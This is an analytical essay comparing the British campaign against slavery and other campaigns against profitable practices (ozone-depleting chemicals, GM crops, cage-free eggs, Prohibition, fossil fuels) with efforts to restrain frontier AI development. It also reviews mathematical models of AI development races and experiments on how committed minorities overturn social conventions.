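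These checks rest on only 25 manufacturers among 546 MPs, so they could easily miss a modest effect. The sample for 1807 is even smaller. Three of the four manufacturers who spoke in the debates of 1806 and 1807 supported abolition, as did 30 of the 46 other speakers, and that difference could be due to chance. The one manufacturer who did not support it was Sir Robert Peel, who had organised the manufacturers' petition of 1806.

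### Allies with little at stake

If this account is roughly right, the campaigners defeated one commercial interest, the West India interest, with the help of another, the manufacturers, who were growing richer and had little to lose. The two groups also overlapped. Four of the 25 manufacturing MPs (16 percent) were Dissenters, compared with about 2 percent of other MPs, and the potter Josiah Wedgwood was both a leading industrialist and a leading abolitionist.

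The phrase "little to lose" also needs qualifying, because Figueroa and Fouka measure an MP's stake in slavery mainly by his links to plantations. A man who owned no plantation could still sell cloth to slave traders, as some Manchester firms did. Manchester depended on slavery most for its raw cotton, much of which enslaved people grew in the United States. The acts of 1807 and 1833 did not affect this supply. Cotton manufacturers could therefore oppose British slavery while still relying on American slavery, so their support does not show that they would have accepted a ban on slave-grown cotton.

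Brown had pointed to something like this alliance. He told 80,000 Hours that he gives no weight to the idea that countries grow kinder as they grow richer, since the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. But he said that anyone who wanted to argue that economic development helped bring about abolition should look to the middle classes, who had enough money to take part in politics but not to own slaves. He also said that the link between abolition and industry needed a fresh study.

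Brown mostly explains why a campaign began, while Figueroa and Fouka mostly explain who joined it. If a charity posts the same leaflet to every town and finds that factory towns give more, it learns who responds to leaflets, but not what anyone would have given without one. Figueroa and Fouka's petitions come from years in which abolitionists were organising nationally, and their method removes whatever affected all parishes equally in a given year, including the campaign itself. Their comparison of parishes therefore cannot show whether manufacturers would have started a movement of their own. We also cannot learn from one country's history how often the same conditions would have produced a movement.

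Other slave economies give a rough idea of how long British slavery might have lasted. Slavery ended in the United States in 1865, after a civil war, and in Cuba and Brazil only in the 1880s, although all three had faced abolitionist pressure for decades. Brown knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable, and thinks slavery could have survived into the twentieth century. British planters were in a weaker position than most slaveholders, because they depended on a distant Parliament where their allies were losing influence. Even so, without the campaigners Parliament would probably not have banned the slave trade in 1807 or freed the slaves in the 1830s. It is harder to rule out that someone else would have taken up the cause by 1860 or 1880, because each later decade would have brought more manufacturers into politics.

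## Other campaigns against profitable practices

British abolition is famous partly because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how often committed minorities win. Suppose a hundred such groups campaign against profitable practices, and ninety of them organise petitions. Ten groups win, including nine that petitioned. Someone who studies only the winners will see that nearly all of them petitioned and may conclude that petitions work, even though the success rate was one in ten both for groups that petitioned and for groups that didn't.

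Researchers who compare AI with technologies that were restrained have mostly looked for cases of restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only cases in which someone could have profited from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) chose technologies whose commercial and political drivers resembled AI's and whose opponents had similar motives, but also looked for cases in which protest might have mattered. Harrison had taken part in AI protests and spent only two to four hours on each case.

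The answer can depend on which cases are compared with AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, compared it with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press, and concluded that nobody had contained one for long. Harrison objects that lone inventors developed most of those technologies, whereas a few rich companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between states.

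Historians may also have the opposite bias and undercount restraint, because technologies nobody built are easy to forget (Maas, 2022, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*). For example, most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began ended without a bomb. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases of restraint, but many still need proper study, and some may be projects that would not have worked anyway. Nobody has a complete list of campaigns from which to draw a fair sample, but a comparison that includes failures and reversals is less likely to mislead.

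### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs brought in about a billion dollars a year. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes the response of DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity.

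Environmental groups publicised the danger of CFCs, and consumers responded before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would take CFCs out of its aerosols. Other brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC sales at risk. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in the late 1970s, while European governments refused to, and American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. Foreign rivals exploited this sacrifice, much as they had exploited Britain's when it abolished its slave trade in 1807.

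The campaign then stalled. New scientific reports in 1982 and 1983 cut the predicted loss of ozone to between 2 and 4 percent, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which alarmed the public and made American regulation likely again.

By then DuPont had less reason to defend CFCs. The aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity, and the real price of CFCs had not risen for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and face fewer competitors, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were available. DuPont therefore needed governments to create the market. In September 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, joining environmentalists in what Maxwell and Briscoe call a coalition of "the green and the greedy". A year later governments signed the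 Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by the same date.

The protocol therefore only partly overrode commercial incentives, because the leading producer expected to gain from it. But the campaigners had helped to create that expectation, since their victory over aerosols made CFCs less profitable and gave the industry less reason to fight the next restriction.

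Governments have phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned substances, according to UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion* (2022). Unusual weather made the 2026 ozone hole the seventh-largest in 48 years, but the US agency NOAA (2026) reported that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. Scientists can also detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. This monitoring depends on continued funding. According to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), the World Meteorological Organization warns that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

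### Genetically modified crops in Europe

American farmers began to plant genetically modified (GM) crops widely in 1996, and companies such as Monsanto expected to sell the seeds in Europe too. Between 1996 and 1999, European opinion turned sharply against GM crops. Harrison attributes this partly to unrelated events, such as the outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which existing campaign groups were ready to exploit. By 1999, European governments had in effect stopped approving new GM crops.

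Anti-GM campaigners put commercial pressure on supermarkets by telling shoppers there which products contained GM ingredients. Non-GM soya and maize were readily available, so a chain could drop the GM ingredients at little cost. Activists also destroyed crops. *We stand in the Luddite legacy* (O'Brien, 2021) describes a Greenpeace raid in which protesters in white decontamination suits cut down a crop and loaded it onto a truck. A jury could not agree on whether this was criminal damage.

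Approvals later resumed, but Europe still grows only about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Harrison guesses that protest raised the probability of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, and that of the first national bans on CFCs by 5 to 25. The campaign kept GM crops almost entirely out of Europe's fields and mostly off its shelves, but European farmers still feed their animals imported soya, most of it genetically modified and grown in the Americas.

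### Cage-free eggs

In the 2010s most American egg-laying hens lived in cages that gave each bird less space than a sheet of office paper. Animal charities had few members and little hope of persuading egg producers, whose costs rise by about a third when they give up cages. The charities instead asked restaurants and food brands to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and threatened those that refused with bad publicity. Eggs are a small part of a restaurant's costs, so switching would hurt it less than damage to its reputation. In September 2015 McDonald's pledged to switch within ten years in the United States and Canada, and well over a hundred companies followed.

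The share of American hens living outside cages rose from about 6 percent in 2015 to about 40 percent in early 2024. McDonald's reached its American cage-free target early, but other companies backed away from their pledges, including the supermarket chain Kroger, which lowered its goal to about 70 percent by 2030. Pledges are easy to check because buyers can audit farms and publish the results, but companies can legally break them.

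Legislation made some of these gains more secure. In 2018, California voters banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, wherever the farm was, so producers in other states could not take over the business by keeping their cages. Parliament, by contrast, made it easier for foreign sugar planters to win business when it equalised the duties in 1846.

### American Prohibition

The American campaign against alcohol most resembles abolition in its methods. The Anti-Saloon League, founded in 1893, raised money and recruited through Protestant churches. It told politicians that its supporters would vote for any candidate who opposed alcohol, whatever the candidate's party or private habits. In close races, a small bloc of these voters could decide the result.

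Prohibition campaigners defeated one of the biggest industries in the United States. Taxes on alcohol had supplied roughly a third of federal revenue, but a federal income tax introduced in 1913 gave the government another source. War with Germany then discredited the brewers, many of whom had German names. The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in January 1919, and a year later it became illegal to make, transport or sell alcoholic drinks. When it took effect, Prohibition was a clear case of a committed minority overriding commercial incentives.

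Enforcement was much harder. Millions of people still wanted to drink, and it was easy to run a small still or smuggle whisky across the Canadian border. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to between 60 and 70 percent. During the Depression, the government wanted its alcohol taxes back, and so did wealthy opponents of the income tax, including Pierre du Pont of the DuPont chemical company. The country repealed the amendment in December 1933.

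*Global prohibition regimes* (Nadelmann, 1990) compares international bans on piracy, slavery, drugs and other activities. Nadelmann concludes that a ban's success depends on commitment, resources and how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement. Prohibition fits this account, since a still in a cellar is much harder to find than a plantation with three hundred slaves.

### Fossil fuels

Of these campaigns, those to limit coal, oil and gas threaten the largest profits. The International Energy Agency put the income of oil and gas producers in 2022 at about $4 trillion. Fossil fuels supply more than four-fifths of the world's energy, so a quick ban would hurt nearly everyone. The Western oil companies that protesters usually target control only about 12 percent of reserves and 15 percent of production. If these companies produced less, other producers, many of them state-owned, could make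 up much of the difference.

Campaigners have still changed some national policies. Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement, began in 2018, and in June 2019 Britain set a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. Harrison thinks the protests brought that target forward by one to three years. But the target is a promise about future behaviour, and worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024.

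Cheaper substitutes have probably done more than sacrifice to threaten the industry. Solar panels fell in price by about 90 percent during the 2010s, and campaigners deserve some credit for this too. In 2000 a German government that included the Green Party guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, creating an early market that helped manufacturers learn to make panels cheaply. German electricity customers paid for this, so a small party did impose a real cost, and the resulting panels could compete with coal without relying on anyone's moral commitment.

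### Six questions about each campaign

| Campaign and result | Profit at stake | Cheap substitute? | Concentrated losers? | Could rivals take over? | Could breaches be detected? | Vote or market lever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British abolition: succeeded | West Indian trade, up to 21% of overseas trade | No | Planters and slave traders, but wider costs too | Yes, and they did | At sea, rarely | Dissenting voters, especially after 1832 |
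| Ozone: succeeded | About $1 billion a year | Dearer, but a small part of a product's price | Small producers; the largest expected to gain | Yes in the 1970s, much less under the treaty | Yes, in the air | Aerosol buyers |
| GM crops in Europe: mostly succeeded | Large for a few seed companies | Yes | Yes | Yes, through imports | Yes, by genetic tests | Supermarkets, Green parties |
| Cage-free eggs: partly succeeded | Savings of about a quarter on production | Fairly cheap | Egg producers | Yes, unless buyers or the law refuse caged eggs | Yes, by audits | Food brands, state ballots |
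| Prohibition: reversed | A leading industry and a major tax | No | Brewers and distillers | Yes, bootleggers | Poorly | Single-issue voters |
| Fossil fuels: limited success | Up to $4 trillion a year | Increasingly, for electricity and cars | Producers and mining regions | Yes | Mostly | Voters in some countries |
| Frontier AI: undecided | Very large, much of it expected | No | A few developers and their investors | Yes | Uncertain | Some founders and scarce staff; votes unproven |

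Seven rows are too few to show how much each factor matters, and several answers depend on judgement. Still, the campaigns against CFCs, GM crops and caged hens all achieved a great deal within about fifteen years, and in each case buyers could switch to a close substitute. Abolitionists had no such substitute to offer and needed decades of naval and electoral pressure.

Frontier AI resembles the abolition and fossil fuel cases more than the ozone case, because a developer that gives up its best model has nothing equally good to sell. Older or more specialised models could replace it only for businesses that do not need the best. Harrison expects companies to resist a phase-out for this reason.

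Detection may also be harder than it was for CFCs. An inspector can recognise a half-built nuclear reactor, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that a data centre training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that an AI ban would probably need more monitoring than other bans because the equipment has so many harmless uses. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could become unable to restrain AI at all as hardware spreads and methods become more efficient. For now, the largest training runs need huge data centres and specialised chips, which are much easier to find than illegal stills.

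Campaigners have the most room to copy the ozone treaty in how they treat rivals. Developing countries at first had little reason to join, since rich countries consumed more than 80 percent of CFCs and had caused the problem. They joined because a fund would help them pay for the change. In 1946, the Soviet Union rejected a less generous proposal, the Baruch Plan, in which the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that some researchers conclude from this that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

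### Olson's argument about small groups

The economist Mancur Olson gave a general reason to expect campaigns like these to fail. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that small groups with much to lose organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a pollution rule would cost each of five factories £2 million a year and be worth £20 a year to each of a million residents. The residents would gain £20 million in total, twice what the factories would lose. But each factory has good reason to spend £500,000 on lobbyists, while few residents will give up an evening to campaign for a £20 benefit, especially since they would get the cleaner air whether or not they helped.

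Fossil fuels fit this argument best. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would be harder than ozone policy because its costs would be concentrated and its benefits widely spread. CFCs reversed this usual pattern, because fewer than half a dozen large producers expected to profit from the treaty, while the costs were spread thinly across the many industries that used the chemicals.

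The GM moratorium and the passage of Prohibition do not fit Olson's theory of collective action. Monsanto and the American brewers were rich, concentrated and well organised, and they lost to people with almost no money at stake. Olson accepted that his theory explains economic lobbies better than religious or charitable ones. Members of a committed moral minority value the result for its own sake, so they will work for it even when they could leave the work to others. Churches had also already done much of the organising for both the Anti-Saloon League and the Dissenters.

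Campaigners can also avoid a direct contest with the group that has most to lose by putting pressure on a third party. Supermarkets lost very little by dropping GM soya, and restaurants lost little by changing which eggs they bought, but their decisions cost seed companies and egg producers a great deal. An AI campaign would need a third party that developers depend on and that could refuse to deal with them without losing much. Chip makers do not qualify because they profit from the same boom. Insurers might, since they gain little from a race to develop AI that could leave them with ruinous claims.

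### How far AI resembles slavery

The worst harms that safety-focused actors fear from AI are still forecasts, so the campaign to protect the ozone layer is a closer precedent than the campaign against slavery. The United States restricted aerosols based on a theory that they damaged the ozone layer, years before anyone discovered the ozone hole. Governments then signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists still disagreed about what had caused the hole. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear scientific consensus among the conditions for the treaty's success, but Maxwell and Briscoe think fear of the hole brought about the treaty before scientists reached that consensus.

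The ozone precedent is also discouraging, because political interest faded when forecasts of ozone loss became milder in the early 1980s and revived only after a visible disaster. Governments could still stop CFC emissions then and wait for the ozone layer to recover, but an AI disaster might come too late to be a useful warning. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a policy as strict as nuclear regulation would still be inadequate.

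Informed people also disagree about AI's dangers far more than they disagreed about whether slaves suffered. The GM case shows that a campaign can win without settling the facts, so winning doesn't mean it was right. In 2016 the American National Academies found no good evidence that GM foods on sale were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. One critic of Harrison's comparison therefore wants AI campaigners to direct politicians towards expert opinion, not just make them fear the voters.

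AI also differs from slave-grown sugar in its benefits. Sugar was pleasant, but ending slavery did not deprive Britons of medical treatment, as stopping AI might. Restraint has also done harm in other fields. AI Impacts estimates that limits on nuclear power have sometimes caused thousands of deaths and cost countries tens of billions of dollars each year, partly because people burned coal instead. It also thinks that deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. A committed minority that overrides commercial incentives can do great harm if it is wrong, which is a reason to prefer narrow restrictions to broad ones and to ask for stronger evidence when a restriction could do more harm.

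Finally, some of AI's most prominent advocates of caution run AI companies, and critics suspect them of seeking rules that would protect their own lead. DuPont was similarly self-interested when it supported limits on CFCs, yet the ozone layer is recovering. The company backed limits that suited its plans and resisted faster cuts. *Du Pont*, a critical study of the company, reports that on 4 March 1988 its chairman was still telling senators that the science did not justify dramatic reductions. DuPont announced a complete phase-out later that month, after new measurements had made stricter rules likely. Congress later taxed the windfall profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce. A similar tax would help test an AI company's motives, since a company willing to pay it on whatever it gained from regulation would be more credible.

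Most people who cite abolition in debates about AI can accept all of these differences, because their claim is about how a few people got a profitable practice onto the political agenda, found allies with less to lose and held a government to its promise. One reader of Harrison's study, who supports nuclear power and GM crops, similarly argued that campaigners can learn effective strategies from the movements against them, even if those movements' goals are misguided. The Anti-Saloon League's methods worked on Congress whether or not alcohol deserved a ban. But a campaign's success can also depend on its moral case. Abolitionists kept their supporters for fifty years partly because nobody could seriously deny what slavery did to people, and a movement whose central claim is still disputed may find it harder to keep supporters that loyal.

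## Mathematical models of committed minorities and AI races

Mathematical models let researchers vary the size of a committed minority, which they can't do with historical cases such as the campaign against the slave trade. In models of social conventions, a small group that never changes its mind can convert everyone else. In race models, developers choose between safe, slower work and unsafe, faster work, and a developer that insists on safety usually loses. The results differ because someone who keeps using an old greeting after everyone else has dropped it gains nothing, whereas a developer that keeps cutting corners on safety after its rivals have stopped may win the whole market.

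### How a stubborn few can change a convention

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studies a simple model of conversation. Each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of their opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people drop any other. If not, the listener adds it and holds both. At the start, a committed group holds A and everyone else holds B. The committed people speak like anyone else but never change their opinion.

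Suppose Ann is committed to A and tells Bob, who holds B. Bob now holds both. He then settles on whichever he hears next. When the committed group is small, nearly everyone Bob meets says B, so he soon returns to B. But while he is wavering, he voices A half the time, which makes other people waver too. If the committed group is large enough, the waverers become so common that they convert one another, and B collapses.

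In a very large population where anyone can meet anyone, the committed group converts everyone once it exceeds about 9.8 percent of the population. Just below that share, about 65 percent of people still hold only the opposing opinion, B. Above the critical share, the time needed to convert everyone grows with the logarithm of the population, so each tenfold increase in population adds the same number of days. Below it, the time grows exponentially with population. If a town of 1,000 people needed a thousand days, a town of 2,000 would need roughly a million.

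The 10 percent figure depends on the model. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, found that a committed group needs about a tenth as many members if they communicate unusually often, and that partisan divisions make its task harder. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts the usual tipping point at 20 to 30 percent, based on earlier experiments and simulations.

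### Why reluctance can help the minority

In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why estimates of the critical share run from 0.3 percent to about 40 percent. Their model lets people talk in groups as well as in pairs, and makes them reluctant to give up a word they already know. In the main version, a group can settle on the speaker's word only if every listener already knows it, and even then it does so only some of the time. Otherwise everyone keeps the words they had, and anyone who did not know the speaker's word learns it.

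In simulations of this model on records of who met whom at a French high school, one committed person usually converted all 327 people in the network when groups that could settle on one word did so about a third of the time. When such groups always settled, one committed person failed. Reluctance to settle protects the new word as well as the old one, because people who have learned the new word do not drop it the next time they hear the old one, so knowledge of it builds up. Extreme reluctance, however, leaves both words in use indefinitely.

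Group size also matters. The minority won under a narrower range of conditions in groups of five than in pairs, but the range widened again in very large groups. A larger group is less likely to consist entirely of people who know the new word, but it converts more people at once when it settles on it.

These results depend on people being able to hold both conventions at once without losing anything. Xie and colleagues say their model suits cases where people lose little by changing their opinion. It could describe how AI researchers come to regard a certain safety test as normal. But a company cannot both release an AI model this month and hold it back, and holding it back costs money however many people approve. A Liverpool merchant who gave up the slave trade in 1800 would have lost income even if all his neighbours had agreed with him.

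### A race in which carelessness pays

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models that cost. Two teams compete over W rounds of development for a final prize B, such as domination of a market. A team that takes safety precautions moves at speed 1 and pays a small cost each round. A team that ignores them avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. The teams also share some income from sales each round, and an unsafe team earns nothing in a round when someone exposes it.

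When the prize is large and close, the sales and the cost of precautions hardly matter. Each team's average payoff per round is then roughly:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team works safely | B/2W | 0 |
| Team works unsafely | (1 − p)sB/W | (1 − p)sB/2W |

Two safe teams finish together and split the prize. An unsafe team finishes in W/s rounds, so it earns s times as much per round, and it wins the whole prize against a safe rival.

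Safe work is better for both teams when two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones:

B/2W > (1 − p)sB/2W, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s

Whether developers will choose safe work is a separate question. Han and colleagues assume a large population of developers who tend to copy whoever earns more. Safe work spreads more easily than unsafe work if it earns more in total against one rival of each kind:

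B/2W + 0 > (1 − p)sB/W + (1 − p)sB/2W, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 appears because an unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, for a total of 3/2, while a safe team's total is only 1/2.

Suppose cutting corners makes a team 50 percent faster, so s = 1.5. Safety is then better for both teams once the probability of disaster exceeds 0.33, but safety spreads only above 0.78. The next table shows the payoffs for a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds.

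| Probability of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Which spreads? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe work, which pays both teams more |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe work, which pays both teams less |
| 0.7 | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | Unsafe work, which pays both teams less |
| 0.8 | 50 | 15 | 30 | Safe work |

At a probability of 0.6, each team does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so both end up with 30 instead of the 50 they would get if both stayed safe. At 0.7, a team that knows its rival is safe gets more by staying safe too. But it gets nothing if it stays safe and its rival does not, so unsafe work still spreads more easily. At probabilities between 0.33 and 0.78, developers would therefore benefit from a rule that they will not follow voluntarily.

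More competitors make this worse, because a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. If each of five teams had a 90 percent chance of being careful, there would still be a 41 percent chance that at least one was not. With five teams, safe work spreads only if the probability of disaster exceeds 0.94, and the same formula gives 0.92 for four.

The lower threshold is a poor guide to the public good because the model counts only the developers' earnings and leaves out everyone outside the race. It also counts earnings per round, so an earlier prize is worth more. If timing did not matter, safe work would be better for both teams at any risk above zero. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the safe rival too, but the thresholds for a short race stayed the same because a safe team racing an unsafe one was already earning almost nothing. The upper threshold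 is more useful because it concerns what developers will do. If they care only about their own earnings, they may keep cutting corners even when this is more likely than not to ruin them.

### Developers who always work safely

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, added a committed minority to this race. They simulated 1,000 developers in networks where most developers had few links and some had very many. Each developer raced against everyone it was linked to, added up its earnings and sometimes copied a neighbour that had earned more. The researchers then made some developers always work safely, starting with the best connected.

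In a short race with a disaster probability of 0.5, converting the best-connected developers greatly reduced unsafe work among the rest, while converting developers with fewer links added much less. The payoffs suggest that this is because well-connected developers can earn more, and others copy high earners. At that level of risk, two safe developers earn about 50 each per round, while an unsafe one earns 75 against a safe rival and 37.5 against an unsafe one. A developer with four links can therefore earn at most 300. Half of the developers start out safe, so a safe developer with 40 links earns about 1,000 from its safe neighbours alone, and its income rises as more neighbours copy it. Neighbours also copy a well-connected unsafe developer, but its income then falls because they now develop as fast as it does.

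In a long race of a million rounds, a single always-safe developer in the best-connected position, out of a thousand developers, was usually enough to make the whole population safe. But safe work already earns more in that race, because the final prize is too distant to matter and Cimpeanu and colleagues assume a 60 percent chance in each round that an unsafe developer is found out and sells nothing. With a disaster probability of 0.3, their formulas give a safe developer about 1 per round against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets only 0.7 and 0.9 against the same rivals. Unsafe work can survive in the network mainly because well-connected developers look successful whatever they do, and the lone safe developer removes the most influential bad example. By the model's standards, the same developer can also do harm, because it stops unsafe work even when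 the risk is so low that everyone would earn more by taking it.

The effect largely disappears when every developer has the same number of links. When every developer raced every other, making 10 percent of them permanently safe had very little effect on the rest. The safe developers had no extra races to earn more from, so the others had no reason to copy them. Dividing each developer's earnings by its number of links also removed most of the benefit of unequal networks, because it offset the extra earnings from having more links. This version of the model may be closer to the AI industry, where a company that enters another market has to pay for more staff and computing power.

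### Promises with penalties

An always-safe developer works carefully even when its rival does not, and the rival can take advantage of this. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied a conditional promise instead. Before the race, two teams can agree to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and only a team that signs and then cheats can be punished. The model has five kinds of team:

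- Enforcers sign, work safely and punish a partner that cheats.
- Free riders sign and work safely but leave the punishing to others.
- Cheats sign and work unsafely.
- Open risk-takers refuse to sign and work unsafely.
- Independents refuse to sign but work safely anyway.

Punishment slows a team down. In the main example, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe team. When punishing slowed the enforcer only slightly, the population did roughly what was best for developers as a whole. Open risk-takers dominated at low risk, enforcers at intermediate risk and independents at high risk. When punishing slowed the enforcer as much as the cheat, which would bring a safe team to a halt, some cheats survived. Punishment by an outside institution gave similar results to punishment by rivals who lost little speed, though a milder penalty was less effective.

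The agreement works because enforcers race unsafely against anyone who refuses to sign, so refusing does not give a team a slow, careful rival to exploit. Britain, by contrast, left the slave trade in 1807 whether or not its rivals followed, and foreign merchants took over much of the business. A safety-focused company could make slowing down conditional on its competitors doing the same, but it would have to be willing to race if they refused, which some of its staff might consider wrong.

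The model also assumes that someone can detect a broken promise and slow down the company that broke it. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to do this. Without a contract or a regulator, a company has few ways to slow a competitor's research, so the model has little bearing on promises that carry no penalty.

### A handful of companies instead of a thousand

These race models assume that always-safe developers never run out of money, which fits the AI industry badly. A simulated developer can earn nothing for thousands of rounds and stay in the network, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to pay for computing power. When Cimpeanu and colleagues gave some always-safe developers extra money or speed, safety improved only slightly. A careful company would therefore have to survive to influence its rivals, but survival might not be enough.

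The assumption that developers imitate successful competitors is also doubtful. Companies copy competitors, but they have to work out what caused the success. A company that leads the market and tests its AI systems carefully may owe its lead to better engineers. Developers in the mathematical models also learn about danger because unsafe teams repeatedly suffer disasters and earn less. Nobody could learn this way from a single catastrophe that destroyed the whole industry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests whether people playing a similar race behave as such models predict.

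The number of developers matters most. A proportion like one in a thousand can't be applied to an industry with four leading American laboratories and a few Chinese competitors. Each company can watch the others and plan its response, so a different kind of model is needed.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories developing AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses the best human scientists. If they race, this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. These figures are illustrative rather than a forecast, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's worked example and chose the strength of competition to fit them.

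The comparison between the two cases is more informative. A racing laboratory demands 33 times as large a cut in danger before it accepts another month's delay, because it bears only a third of the extra danger it creates and a lead improves its own chance of winning the market. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. If one laboratory slows slightly, its rivals slow too when the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each laboratory would keep without it, and speed up when the prize is smaller.

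The result also depends on how much it helps to be first. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most models of AI development assume an arms race or a winner-take-all market, and that neither has to be true. When Gan halves the advantage of arriving early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about what companies can do without a rule. In their model, two firms that care only about profit choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.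 When the danger is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

A committed company could matter most in this middle range. In one example, a firm with a small lead can race or can keep pace with safety research until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has traded its lead for a short period of safety, which lowers the value of its future profits by about 1.5 percent, from 0.3448 to 0.3396. A firm that cared only about profit would not slow down if it expected its rival to keep racing, but owners who put safety first could accept that loss for a chance that the rival would slow down too. The loss is small partly because of the numbers in the example, and real investors might demand much more.

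The rival also has to be able to see the slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that keep new models secret until they release them. A longer delay before release lets a firm that abandons the slowdown build a bigger lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, the slowdown can then last only if this delay is short enough.

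## Laboratory experiments on minorities and races

Models of conventions and AI races simulate people who follow rules set by researchers, while laboratory experiments record what paid volunteers choose in similar situations. In these experiments, a committed minority of about a quarter can overturn a convention when the new one pays as well as the old, but people are much slower to copy restraint when it costs them money.

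### Renaming a face

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and put in ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a picture of a face. In every round, the software paired people at random, and both partners typed a name for the face at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Afterwards they saw only their partner's answer. Participants didn't know how big their group was and weren't paid for group-wide agreement, but each group soon settled on one name.

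Confederates of the researchers then began to use a different name and stuck to it whatever their partners typed. They made up between 15 and 35 percent of each group, and the other members could not tell them from ordinary participants. Each of the five trials had two groups, one with less than 25 percent confederates and one with 25 percent or more.

No minority below 25 percent succeeded, and the largest of these was 21 percent. By the final round, an average of 6 percent of the other participants in those groups were using the new name. Every minority of 25 percent or more succeeded, with those of 25 to 27 percent converting between 72 and 100 percent of the others and one of 31 percent converting everyone. In one trial, the minority that failed and the minority that succeeded differed in size by one person.

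The experiment gives only a rough estimate of the threshold, because none of its ten groups had a minority between 21 and 25 percent. The researchers also built a model in which people choose the name they have heard most often in their last twelve encounters. It predicted 80 percent of the participants' choices and put the threshold at about 24 percent for a large population. Xie and colleagues' model, in which people do not count how often they have heard each option, put it at about 10 percent. Centola and colleagues do not expect the threshold to be 25 percent everywhere.

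### What moves the threshold

A minority must be larger to overturn a convention when people have longer memories. In the model of the naming task, it must make up about 40 percent of the population if people remember their last hundred encounters. If each person meets only a few others, the minority can be slightly smaller than usual, but it must still exceed 20 percent.

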